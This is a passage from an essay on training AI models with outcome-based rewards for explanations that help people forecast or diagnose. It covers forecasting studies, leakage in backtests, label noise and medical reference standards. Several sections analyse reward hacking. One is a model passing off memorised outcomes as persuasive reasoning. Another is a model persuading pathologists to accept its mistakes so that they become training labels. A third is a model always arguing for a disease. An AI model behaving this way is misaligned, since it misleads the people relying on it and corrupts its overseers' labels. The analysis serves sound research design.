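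A decision simulator would help here. The trainer would show people a wide range of explanations while the questions were open, record their forecasts and fit a simulator to them. After the questions resolved, the trainer could score any number of new explanations against the outcomes, using simulated readers who still didn't know them. But simulators like the one in HD-RL are built on a language model. If that model had been trained on later news, the simulated readers' forecasts might drift towards the true outcome regardless of the explanation, which would make bad explanations look effective.

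Existing archives of human forecasts can't replace this data. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies ways to combine human and AI judgments, uses 1,055 forecasts that 111 people made on 52 geopolitical questions without access to any model's predictions. Forecasts like these show how well people do unaided, but not how they respond to an explanation.

### People who forecast with AI help

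The largest experiment on this subject used a model from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023 and the dollar–rouble exchange rate.

Participants could each chat with a randomly assigned AI assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told to give no forecasts. The control group's average error, on a standardised scale, was 0.89. It was 0.68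 (24% lower) with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 (28% lower) with the deliberately bad one.

The bad assistant helped as much as the good one, even though the good one was closer on all six questions when the researchers asked both for direct forecasts. For example, the good assistant's forecast of the number of AI papers that would appear in December was 55% too low, and the bad one's was 322% too high. The result seems to be due to a single question, about the bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of the computing power that runs it. The true figure was enormous, and some people apparently confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's group gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher than the other group's, and so came closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

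Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out after seeing the data, and they present the analysis without it as exploratory. The reversal is a reason for caution about training on such results. The experiment had 5,946 forecasts but only six outcomes, and including or excluding one question changed which assistant looked better. Another thousand participants would have shown more precisely how people responded to those six questions, but little about which assistant would help on a new one. The experiment also can't show whether having an assistant is better than having none, because every group had one.

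AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. *AI-Augmented Predictions* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform answering 50% every time. By late 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported a system whose accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with market prices on resolved Kalshi and Polymarket events. Several, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly better than the prices.

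People with access to such models don't necessarily forecast as accurately as the models do. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people into small teams to forecast live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams worked without AI, and others had one of four language models. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the models alone averaged 0.055.

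| How people worked | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The nine people who went back and forth with the model came close to the market's score of 0.035. The nine who used it to check an earlier guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming sorted people into these styles after watching them work, and the successful nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so the table doesn't show that the style caused the accuracy. The groups are also tiny, and Ming describes the study as a pilot. Overall, people who had a model averaged about 0.136, only a little better than people without one and far worse than the models alone.

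If that gap is real, a reward based on outcomes has plenty of room to improve readers' forecasts, but it may not encourage much explaining. When the model forecasts much better than the reader, the explanation with the highest reward is likely to be whatever gets the reader to adopt the model's number. That would improve readers' accuracy overall but leave them worse off when the model is wrong.

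### How many outcomes it takes to rule out luck

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that single outcome doesn't make the forecast right or wrong. Skill can be judged only over many questions, more than most people expect.

Take a series of unrelated events that each have a true chance of 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 every time and another says 0.6. When an event happens, the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.16, a lead of 0.07 for the better forecaster. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average lead per question is

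0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The lead on a single question is either +0.07 or −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√*n*. A common rule of thumb is to take a lead seriously only if it is at least two standard errors. An average lead of 0.01 reaches that threshold when 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 340.

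After 100 questions, the worse forecaster is ahead about 12% of the time. With 340, the expected lead equals two standard errors, so the observed lead passes that mark only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 680 questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with Polymarket prices, reports a similar calculation. Detecting a lead of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved predictions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. The number needed depends on how widely the scores vary.

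The same arithmetic applies to explanations. If one style of explanation led every reader to a probability of 0.7 and another led every reader to 0.6, a trainer would need the same 340 questions to tell the styles apart, whether ten people or ten thousand read each explanation. Adding readers averages out the differences between people, but not the chance in each question's outcome, which all its readers share.

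Correlation between outcomes makes this worse. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.01, which is too small to notice by looking, 340 questions are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 100.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities, while a reckless one assumes a winner and answers everything on that basis, scoring extremely well half the time and terribly the other half. Someone who tests many forecasters and picks the top scorer will probably pick a reckless one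 that guessed right.

The same thing could happen to a single model in training. If the training period contains one election, the forecasts that assumed the actual winner score best on hundreds of questions at once, and the model learns to make bolder forecasts than the evidence justified. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, which seems just as sound for training.

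### Leaks from the future

A backtest, which tests a forecaster on past events, is fair only if the forecaster cannot know what happened next. Paleka and colleagues found several ways this condition fails, some of them hard to spot.

A question's inclusion in a test can give its answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question in a 2025 test because it had resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. In one published benchmark, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew the date of the test.

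Search engines leak too. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, and the top results concerned American electoral politics, an association that the date acquired only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data aren't guarantees either. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that took place that November, once a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. (It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting.)

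Foresight Learning avoids many of these problems. Its questions come from articles that existed at the time, its training events fall after Qwen's cutoff, and the model reads a fixed set of dated news instead of searching. But information can still leak from one training question to another. A model that learns an election result from one question can use it to answer the next, which may ask who will win the primaries. Paleka and colleagues point out that putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then always just been trained on events up to the day before, so it practises only short-range forecasts.

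With a human reader, a leak could be harder to detect, because it would reach the reader as an argument. A model that has partly memorized a company's collapse might write a persuasive paragraph about its debts. Readers would forecast the collapse, the label would confirm their forecast, and training would reward the paragraph as though the model had predicted the collapse. On questions about the real future, the model would have no memorized outcome to draw on, but its paragraphs would be just as persuasive.

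### Badly written questions

In April 2026, Kalshi ran a market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" A contract on one Claude model would pay out if it was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April, but the published rule didn't specify a ranking. Gu and colleagues, who were running a trading agent on Kalshi at the time, pointed out that the well-known rankings can disagree on any given day, so the label depended on which one the exchange's staff chose. They excluded the market from their experiment. Later monthly versions specify the LM Arena leaderboard.

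Another Kalshi market will be settled by a precise rule. The winner is the company whose model leads the "Coding Average" ranking on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, and later revisions of the ranking won't count. In late August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, traders were paying nearly 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic wins, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35%. Despite this gap, both forecasts will be scored against the same outcome.

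A vague question does more damage when the trainer is rewarding explanations. Readers of the April market had to guess which ranking would count, so an explanation could have earned reward by pointing them to the ranking Kalshi chose, even though a sound account of which model was better could have lost it.

Precise rules don't remove this problem altogether, because what a rule measures may differ from what people want to know. Gu and colleagues describe a trade on whether America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The government had announced the release of 172 million barrels, so traders expected a lower figure. The AI agent noticed that the official weekly report would count the oil as of 7 a.m. on a Friday, before any deliveries under the first contracts could show up. It bought at 12 cents and sold the next day at 87. An explanation that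 made this point would have earned a high reward but told readers almost nothing about how much oil the country was going to have.

Some labels are wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI system with a search tool resolves questions, and Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets mistakenly or controversially. They also show that random errors can make an honest forecast score worse than a cautious one under the logarithmic rule, the same distortion that wrong labels cause in HD-RL. As in HD-RL, systematic mistakes are more serious. If a resolver tended to answer "no" whenever newspapers didn't report an event, the model would learn to forecast newspaper coverage instead of the event. Discarding unclear cases, as Turtel and colleagues do, reduces both kinds of error, but the model then never trains on events that end ambiguously.

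### Questions that resolve in decades

All of these studies use short horizons: a day in FutureWorld, days to weeks in Foresight Learning, and about five weeks in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment. Gu and colleagues' agent ignored any market that closed more than 14 days ahead, to avoid tying up its money. A trainer has a similar problem, because the reward for a 25-year forecast arrives long after everyone has stopped using the model.

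Backtesting doesn't solve this problem for long-range questions. To practise on forecasts from 2000 about 2025, a developer would need a model trained on nothing written since 2000. The developer could perhaps build one from older text, which is far scarcer, but couldn't recruit readers who remembered nothing since then. Luck is also harder to rule out. Even with thousands of questions about 2025 as seen from 2000, the answers would depend on the same wars, financial crises and inventions, so the correlation between them would probably be far above 0.01. Independent periods would be better, but a century contains only four that are 25 years long.

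Simulation can shorten the wait where people understand the process well enough to simulate it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, simulated 90 days at a produce wholesaler, where a buyer who fails to fill orders one week loses business in the following weeks. After training on records from the simulator, an open model kept its commitments to customers more consistently, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain may be zero. These results are modest for a 90-day problem with plentiful data on prices and sales, and no comparable simulator exists for the politics or technology of 2050.

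Skill might still carry over, so that a model trained on questions about next month also explains the middle of the century better, since some habits, such as starting from base rates, apply at any range. But a direct test would take decades. Trainers also can't simply reward the reasoning that people find most convincing. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, found that people's ratings of forecasters' written reasons had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. Any reward given this year for an explanation about 2050 has to rest on an earlier signal, such as a rubric or an event along the way, and somebody has to show that the signal tracks the outcome.

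## What counts as the right answer in medicine?

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong on the day a doctor makes it, whereas a forecast has no right answer until events settle it. To score a diagnosis, somebody still has to choose a way of finding out whether, for example, the patient has a tumour. Medical researchers call this method the reference standard. It may be a test, a panel of experts or the patient's later history. Many people call the result the "ground truth", but Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that current guidance prefers "reference standard" where the labels can be uncertain.

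A trainer who rewards explanations for leading doctors to correct diagnoses takes the labels from a reference standard, along with its delays and mistakes.

### Four ways of finding out

The most direct way to diagnose many diseases is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of the suspect tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Results take days or weeks. At three National Health Service (NHS) health boards in Wales, the median wait for a stomach biopsy result was 9 to 15 working days for urgent cases and 14 to 26 for routine ones, depending on the board (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*).

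A biopsy result is still a pathologist's reading of a slide. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists matched an expert consensus 75.3% of the time. The figure was 48% for atypia, a borderline condition in which cells look abnormal but not cancerous. In another study, pathologists who read the same atypia slide twice reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Biopsy results also exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to biopsy, just as the outcomes of bail decisions are seen only for defendants whom a judge released.

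When there is no tissue to sample, or no good reason to sample it, researchers often turn to a panel of experts. Several doctors look at the same scan or notes, then vote or talk until they agree. This can produce an answer within days and requires only the experts' time. But the panel often has only the information the original doctor had, so if a tumour doesn't show on the scan, the panel will miss it too.

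Follow-up means waiting to see what illness the patient turns out to have. It can reveal diseases that every doctor missed at the time, but it takes months or years, and it is hard to tell whether a disease was already there or began later. Some patients also move away or die of something else before the answer is known.

The result of a treatment is sometimes also evidence about the diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a bacterial chest infection may prescribe antibiotics and take the patient's recovery as confirmation. This answer often comes within a week or two, but it is probably the least reliable of the four. Many infections clear up without treatment, so a patient can recover even if the diagnosis was wrong. Treatment can also fail when the diagnosis was right, because some bacteria resist the drug. If a trainer used recovery as the label, an explanation that persuaded doctors to prescribe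 antibiotics for the common cold would earn a high reward.

### How long to wait after a mammogram

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured how much the length of follow-up matters. Using VAI.B, a Swedish collection of mammograms (X-rays used to screen for breast cancer), they compared three AI systems with the original decisions of radiologists, who had read each image in pairs. They repeated the comparison for follow-up periods of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months, counting a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within that period after her mammogram.

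With a 12-month period, the radiologists flagged 93% of the cancers. With 24 months they flagged 73%, with 36 months 54%, and with 48 months 33%. The percentage fell because more women counted as having cancer, while the radiologists' decisions stayed the same. The radiologists beat all three AI systems when the period was 12 or 24 months, but the systems matched them when it was 36.

The likely reason is that radiologists' decisions affect when a cancer goes on record. If they flag a mammogram, the woman has further tests and any cancer is diagnosed within weeks. If they miss a tumour, usually nobody knows until she has symptoms or comes back for her next screening, which in Sweden is about two years later. A one-year record therefore contains mostly cancers that the radiologists found. If an AI system spots a cancer that is not yet on record, its finding counts as a false alarm.

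For every 100 cancers on record after one year, the radiologists flagged 93. If those 93 are 54% of the cancers on record after three years, the three-year record contains about 172. The one-year label would count the additional 72 women as healthy. This estimate assumes that almost every woman whom the radiologists correctly flagged got her diagnosis within the first year. An explanation that drew a radiologist's attention to one of those 72 tumours would lose reward under the one-year label and gain it under the three-year label.

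But not all of the 72 had a tumour that anyone could have seen, because some of the cancers will have developed after the mammogram. A shorter follow-up would include fewer of these, but it would also leave out more of the cancers that the radiologists missed, so no period gives the right list.

Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up period that doesn't favour the radiologists. Their evidence is that the AI systems match the radiologists' accuracy at that point, but this would show that the bias had gone only if we already knew that the systems were as good as the radiologists. A better argument is that 36 months includes the next round of screening, which gives doctors a second chance to find what they missed. One systematic review concluded that 94% of the AI systems it covered were less accurate than radiologists, and Schurz and colleagues think that short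 follow-up probably explains this.

Waiting three years also makes the training data old. Schurz and colleagues had to leave out their most recent images because follow-up wasn't complete. Hospitals also replace their equipment during the wait. When the researchers set an AI system's alarm threshold on images from GE machines and applied it to images from Philips machines, false alarms rose by between 63% and 442%, depending on the system. A model that learned to explain older images could have similar trouble with newer ones.

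### How often doctors disagree

Some of the most detailed evidence on disagreement among physicians comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians read an AI's reply and marked whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94% of cases had only two graders, there was usually no majority to supply a label when they disagreed.

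Choosing different physicians wouldn't have reduced the disagreement much. Differences between strict and lenient graders explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between the criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was due to the particular case or to chance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases the graders would disagree on, using the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the conversation, but did little better than guessing.

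Missing information did make a difference. Another group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where facts were missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where there was neither kind of uncertainty. Perhaps doctors can agree that a question is open, and so agree that a good reply should admit it. A trainer can add missing facts to a case before paying for more opinions, but the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain.

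Doctors disagree about diagnoses as well as about how to mark an AI's replies. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders, in which clinicians separately assessed the same patients. For major depression, the clinicians' agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Why experts score badly on uncertain cases

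When doctors disagree about a case, a doctor's score on it is weak evidence of skill. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simple model in which the label is the majority opinion of a group of experts, held by a share *p* of them. Another expert with the same training will match the label with probability *p*, so that expert's expected accuracy over many such cases is also *p*.

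If *p* is 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of getting at least 80 cases out of 100 right. If *p* is 0.6, that chance is about 1 in 60,000. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets about 50 right whatever *p* is. As *p* falls towards 0.5, the expert's score becomes impossible to tell apart from the coin-tosser's.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this against 500 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists set the labels, and three others read the same images. When all five agreed, the other three matched the label 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the other three matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

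The uncertainty also hid weaknesses in AI models. When the five had agreed on whether an image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the radiologists were 98% accurate and GPT-5.1 was 72% accurate. When the five had split, the radiologists were 67% accurate and GPT-5.1 was 60% accurate. The gap shrank from 26 points to 7, although the model had not improved. An outcome-grounded reward would have the same trouble telling a helpful explanation from a useless one on the images where the five had split.

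Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they extend the argument to any classifier, human or machine. Suppose that 60% of all radiologists would call an image abnormal and that a panel of five decides by majority. The panel will say "abnormal" about 68% of the time. A model that has learned the majority view, and always says "abnormal" for such images, will match the panel 68% of the time. One radiologist from the same population will match it only 54% of the time, because that radiologist sometimes takes the minority view. The model does better even though it has no more information about the patient. A reward based on panel labels would therefore train a model to explain what most doctors would think.

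### How many experts set the label

Developers can measure disagreement between experts only by asking more than one, and many don't. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 AI products for analysing eye images that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. The published studies of these products used 167 datasets to measure accuracy. A single person set the labels in 17% of the datasets, two people in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The studies didn't report how many people labelled the remaining third.

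If a dataset has only one grader, nobody can calculate what Elangovan and colleagues call *p*, so the lack of visible disagreement doesn't mean that *p* is 1. Studies with several graders settled disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by asking a senior doctor. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the senior doctor's verdict is just one more opinion, since another senior doctor might have decided differently.

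The graders also usually looked at the same photograph as the AI, so they couldn't correct for anything the photograph failed to show. A few studies took their labels from a better source, such as a clinical eye exam with the pupil dilated, which can show that the AI and the graders were both wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement in the label

When a panel of doctors disagrees, a trainer doesn't have to reduce their judgments to a single answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the diagnosis of myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria require that at least 10% of the marrow cells be cancerous plasma cells. Doctors estimate this percentage partly by counting cells under a microscope, but plasma cells vary a lot in appearance, and experienced doctors classify borderline cells differently.

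Suppose a smear has 500 cells. Five doctors all agree that 47 are plasma cells, and they split three to two in favour on another six. A majority vote counts all six, giving 53 plasma cells, or 10.6%. If one doctor in the majority changed sides on each of the six, the count would be 47, or 9.4%. The patient would go from above the 10% threshold to below it, and neither set of majority labels would show that the result was close.

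A soft label records how the doctors split. Each disputed cell is labeled 0.6, the share of doctors who called it a plasma cell, rather than "plasma cell". The count becomes 47 + 6 × 0.6 = 50.6, or about 10.1%, which is too close to the threshold to rely on.

Soft labels change the reward as well. With a majority label, a reader earns 1 for answering "plasma cell" for a disputed cell and 0 for answering "not a plasma cell". With a soft label of 0.6, those answers earn 0.6 and 0.4. The gap falls from 1 to 0.2, so disputed cells influence the training much less than cells that everyone agrees on. If readers state a probability and the trainer uses a proper scoring rule, the best forecast for this cell is 60%. Training would then favour explanations that leave readers as unsure as the experts are.

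But a soft label measures how many doctors said yes, which isn't the same as the chance that they are right. Five doctors may split three to two over a blurred scan when a biopsy would give a definite answer. Elangovan and colleagues add that, even with soft labels, an expert's score on a test made up of uncertain cases can fall to the level of guessing.

### Estimating which experts make mistakes

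Another approach is to estimate each expert's reliability from the votes themselves. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model, from 1979. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each expert's error rate by comparing their answers with the guess, gives more weight to the experts who seem more accurate, and makes a new guess. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. A related method called STAPLE does this for outlines, such as the edge of a tumour on a scan, and latent-class models do it for medical tests when there is no perfect test to compare them with.

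The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose that the model has estimated one doctor to be 95% accurate and two others to be 60% accurate, and that a disease is as likely to be present as absent. The first doctor says it is present and the other two say it is absent. The odds that it is present are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 8.4

which is a probability of about 89%.

This works only if the doctors make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker doctors trained together and misread the same images, they will often agree, so the model will overestimate their accuracy and give them more weight and the better doctor less. Olayinka cites research showing that latent-class models can overstate accuracy when their assumptions fail, and that shared errors between a test and an imperfect reference standard can make the test look either better or worse than it is.

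Olayinka's own study found that the choice of assumptions can matter a lot. Five pathologists had marked cell nuclei in images of breast cancer, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. Olayinka compared their marks with the output of a separate AI system to estimate how often a new pathologist would agree with that system. The estimates ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on assumptions such as how closely the AI's mistakes resembled the pathologists'.

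The study also shows that individual labels can change even when average agreement does not. The pathologists agreed with the AI system about 55% of the time both with and without suggestions. Yet in 19.6% of 5,188 comparisons, a pathologist agreed with it on a nucleus in one round and disagreed in the other. The average stayed stable because almost equal numbers of changes went in each direction. Because the round without suggestions always came first, the changes could be due to the suggestions, to experience or to ordinary inconsistency.

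### When an AI helps to set its own answers

An algorithm's suggestions may influence doctors as they label. An AI can also affect the labels by determining which ones get a second look, as in Aslam and colleagues' study of stomach biopsies.

The study covered 848 consecutive cases in Wales between March and June 2025. NHS pathologists first diagnosed them without AI. The researchers then ran a commercial system, Ibex Gastric AI, on the same slides. Where the system agreed with the pathologist, the original diagnosis became the reference standard. Where it disagreed, at least two expert pathologists reviewed the case, knowing the system's result, and ordered further tests if needed. The system detected all 40 cancers in the final count, a sensitivity of 100%. It also flagged eight abnormalities that the pathologists had missed, including a cancer that one of them had reported as a benign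 ulcer.

Those eight finds were valuable, and extra staining of the tissue confirmed the missed cancer. But the 100% sensitivity leaves out any cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed. Because the two agreed in such cases, nobody reviewed the slide, and the study counted the AI's answer as correct. If they both missed two cancers, the true sensitivity would be 40 out of 42, or about 95%. The study can't show how many they both missed.

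The reviewers also knew the AI's verdict, which could have made them more willing to accept it. They didn't always defer to it, since 23 of its cancer alerts were still counted as false alarms in the end. Several of the researchers work for Ibex, which is another reason to want a blind review. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where the AI and the pathologist agreed, without showing reviewers either verdict, would give an estimate of how many cancers both had missed. Ong and colleagues found the same shortcut in some of the eye studies with a single grader, where experts looked again only at images on which the grader and the AI disagreed.

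This matters more when the labels are used for training. If an AI's explanations persuaded pathologists to accept its mistakes, and agreement exempted those cases from review, the mistakes would become labels. The AI would then be rewarded for persuading pathologists to accept them.

### Two trials with known answers

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing cases that already have an accepted answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 such cases. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz that shows a medical image with a short description of the patient. The radiologists wrote each diagnosis in their own words instead of choosing from the quiz's options. One group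 had no AI help, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no reasoning | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
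| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly helped, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. The lists did worst, perhaps because five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice when the AI is wrong. The comparison with lists supports this, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no reasoning followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The 30% also rests on only four of the 20 cases, the ones where GPT-4's step-by-step advice was wrong.

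Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Readers of step-by-step advice still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But their advantage was no longer significant on the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, and readers of the lists did about as well (95.8% against 94.0%). Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most.

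The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so step-by-step reasoning would have earned a clearly higher reward only if the reward were based on their diagnostic accuracy instead of their ratings. The trial took place in late 2025 with GPT-4, which was already an old model. Newer models would probably give better advice in every format, so the ranking may change.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult cases of kidney disease. The 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, named up to three possible diagnoses for each of up to ten written cases. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. Clinicians with AI answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. Their final answers were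 right 57.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

In 178 instances the clinicians' first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the clinicians corrected themselves in only 85. Better explanations could have helped in many of the other 93, because the model already had the right answer and only had to convince the doctor.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report that harmful advice was rare, since only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right. The number of correct answers followed by a wrong suggestion must have been smaller, possibly much smaller, so the trial provides little evidence of how often bad advice misleads people. Clinicians in the AI group were also right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, which is worse than the group without AI, perhaps because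 they put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

### What these trials could offer as a reward

A trainer could use either set of cases straight away. Each case already has an assigned diagnosis, and explanations that lead doctors to it would earn a high reward. The cases are also hard enough for advice to matter.

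However, the trials are too small to fit a decision simulator like the one in HD-RL. Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 decisions but used only 60 pieces of advice, three for each of 20 cases. That is enough to compare three formats but far too little to predict how doctors would respond to a new explanation. Matching the 21,263 decisions behind Shu and colleagues' simulator would take more than a thousand radiologists judging 20 cases each. The nephrology trial compared having AI suggestions with having none, so it can't show which of two explanations works better.

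A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose cases with known answers. Spitzer and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate the difficulty of a random sample of quiz cases, then left out those that seemed too easy or too hard, such as very rare diseases known only from individual case reports. Bentegeac and colleagues say that their cases provide selected information around a single diagnosis, whereas real records are scattered and incomplete. Such cases leave out patients with several illnesses at once, patients whose records lack an important fact, and patients whose illness is never diagnosed. It is unclear whether an AI trained to explain the selected cases would also help doctors with these patients.

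Every case in a diagnostic quiz has a diagnosis, so people with nothing seriously wrong are missing too. In Aslam and colleagues' study, by contrast, only 149 of the 848 biopsies showed any of the conditions the researchers were looking for. A model trained on quiz cases would never be rewarded for leading a doctor to conclude, correctly, that there was nothing to find. It could learn to argue for a disease every time, which in ordinary practice would lead to needless tests and treatment.

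A quiz also tests only the diagnosis, while doctors must decide whether to order a scan, start a treatment or wait. Doctors who agree on the diagnosis can reasonably choose differently, and a label naming the disease can't show which choice was better.

Taking patients as they arrive, as Aslam and colleagues did, would bring back healthy, complicated and undiagnosed patients, but each of them would still need a right answer. For most of the Welsh patients, the label was one pathologist's reading that the AI agreed with.

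## What can stand in for a missing answer?

A cancer trial that waits to see how long its patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure whether the tumours shrink instead. Shrinkage is a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for a later one. Trainers who lack the right answer need a stand-in too, which could be an early result, a simulated one, a grade for careful reasoning, or the partial knowledge of experts and other people. Training will then favour whatever improves the stand-in, which may not help people decide correctly.

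### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction of a later outcome. Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes help pupils finish high school. It randomly assigns pupils to small or ordinary classes and tests them at the end of the year, but it can't wait for them to graduate. It also has records of older pupils' test scores and graduation, but not their class sizes.

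A researcher uses the older records to work out how the chance of graduating rises with each score. Suppose each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point rise. If small classes add 4 points in maths and 2 in reading, their predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

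The prediction is right under three conditions. The pupils in small and ordinary classes must be alike in other ways, which random assignment ensures. Test scores must have the same link with graduation among the new pupils as in the older records. And class size must affect graduation only through the test scores, so that once you know a pupil's scores, knowing the class size tells you nothing more about the pupil's chances of graduating. Statisticians call this condition surrogacy. It fails if small classes also teach persistence, which the tests don't measure. The district can't detect this failure in its data, because no pupil's record shows both class size and whether the pupil graduated.

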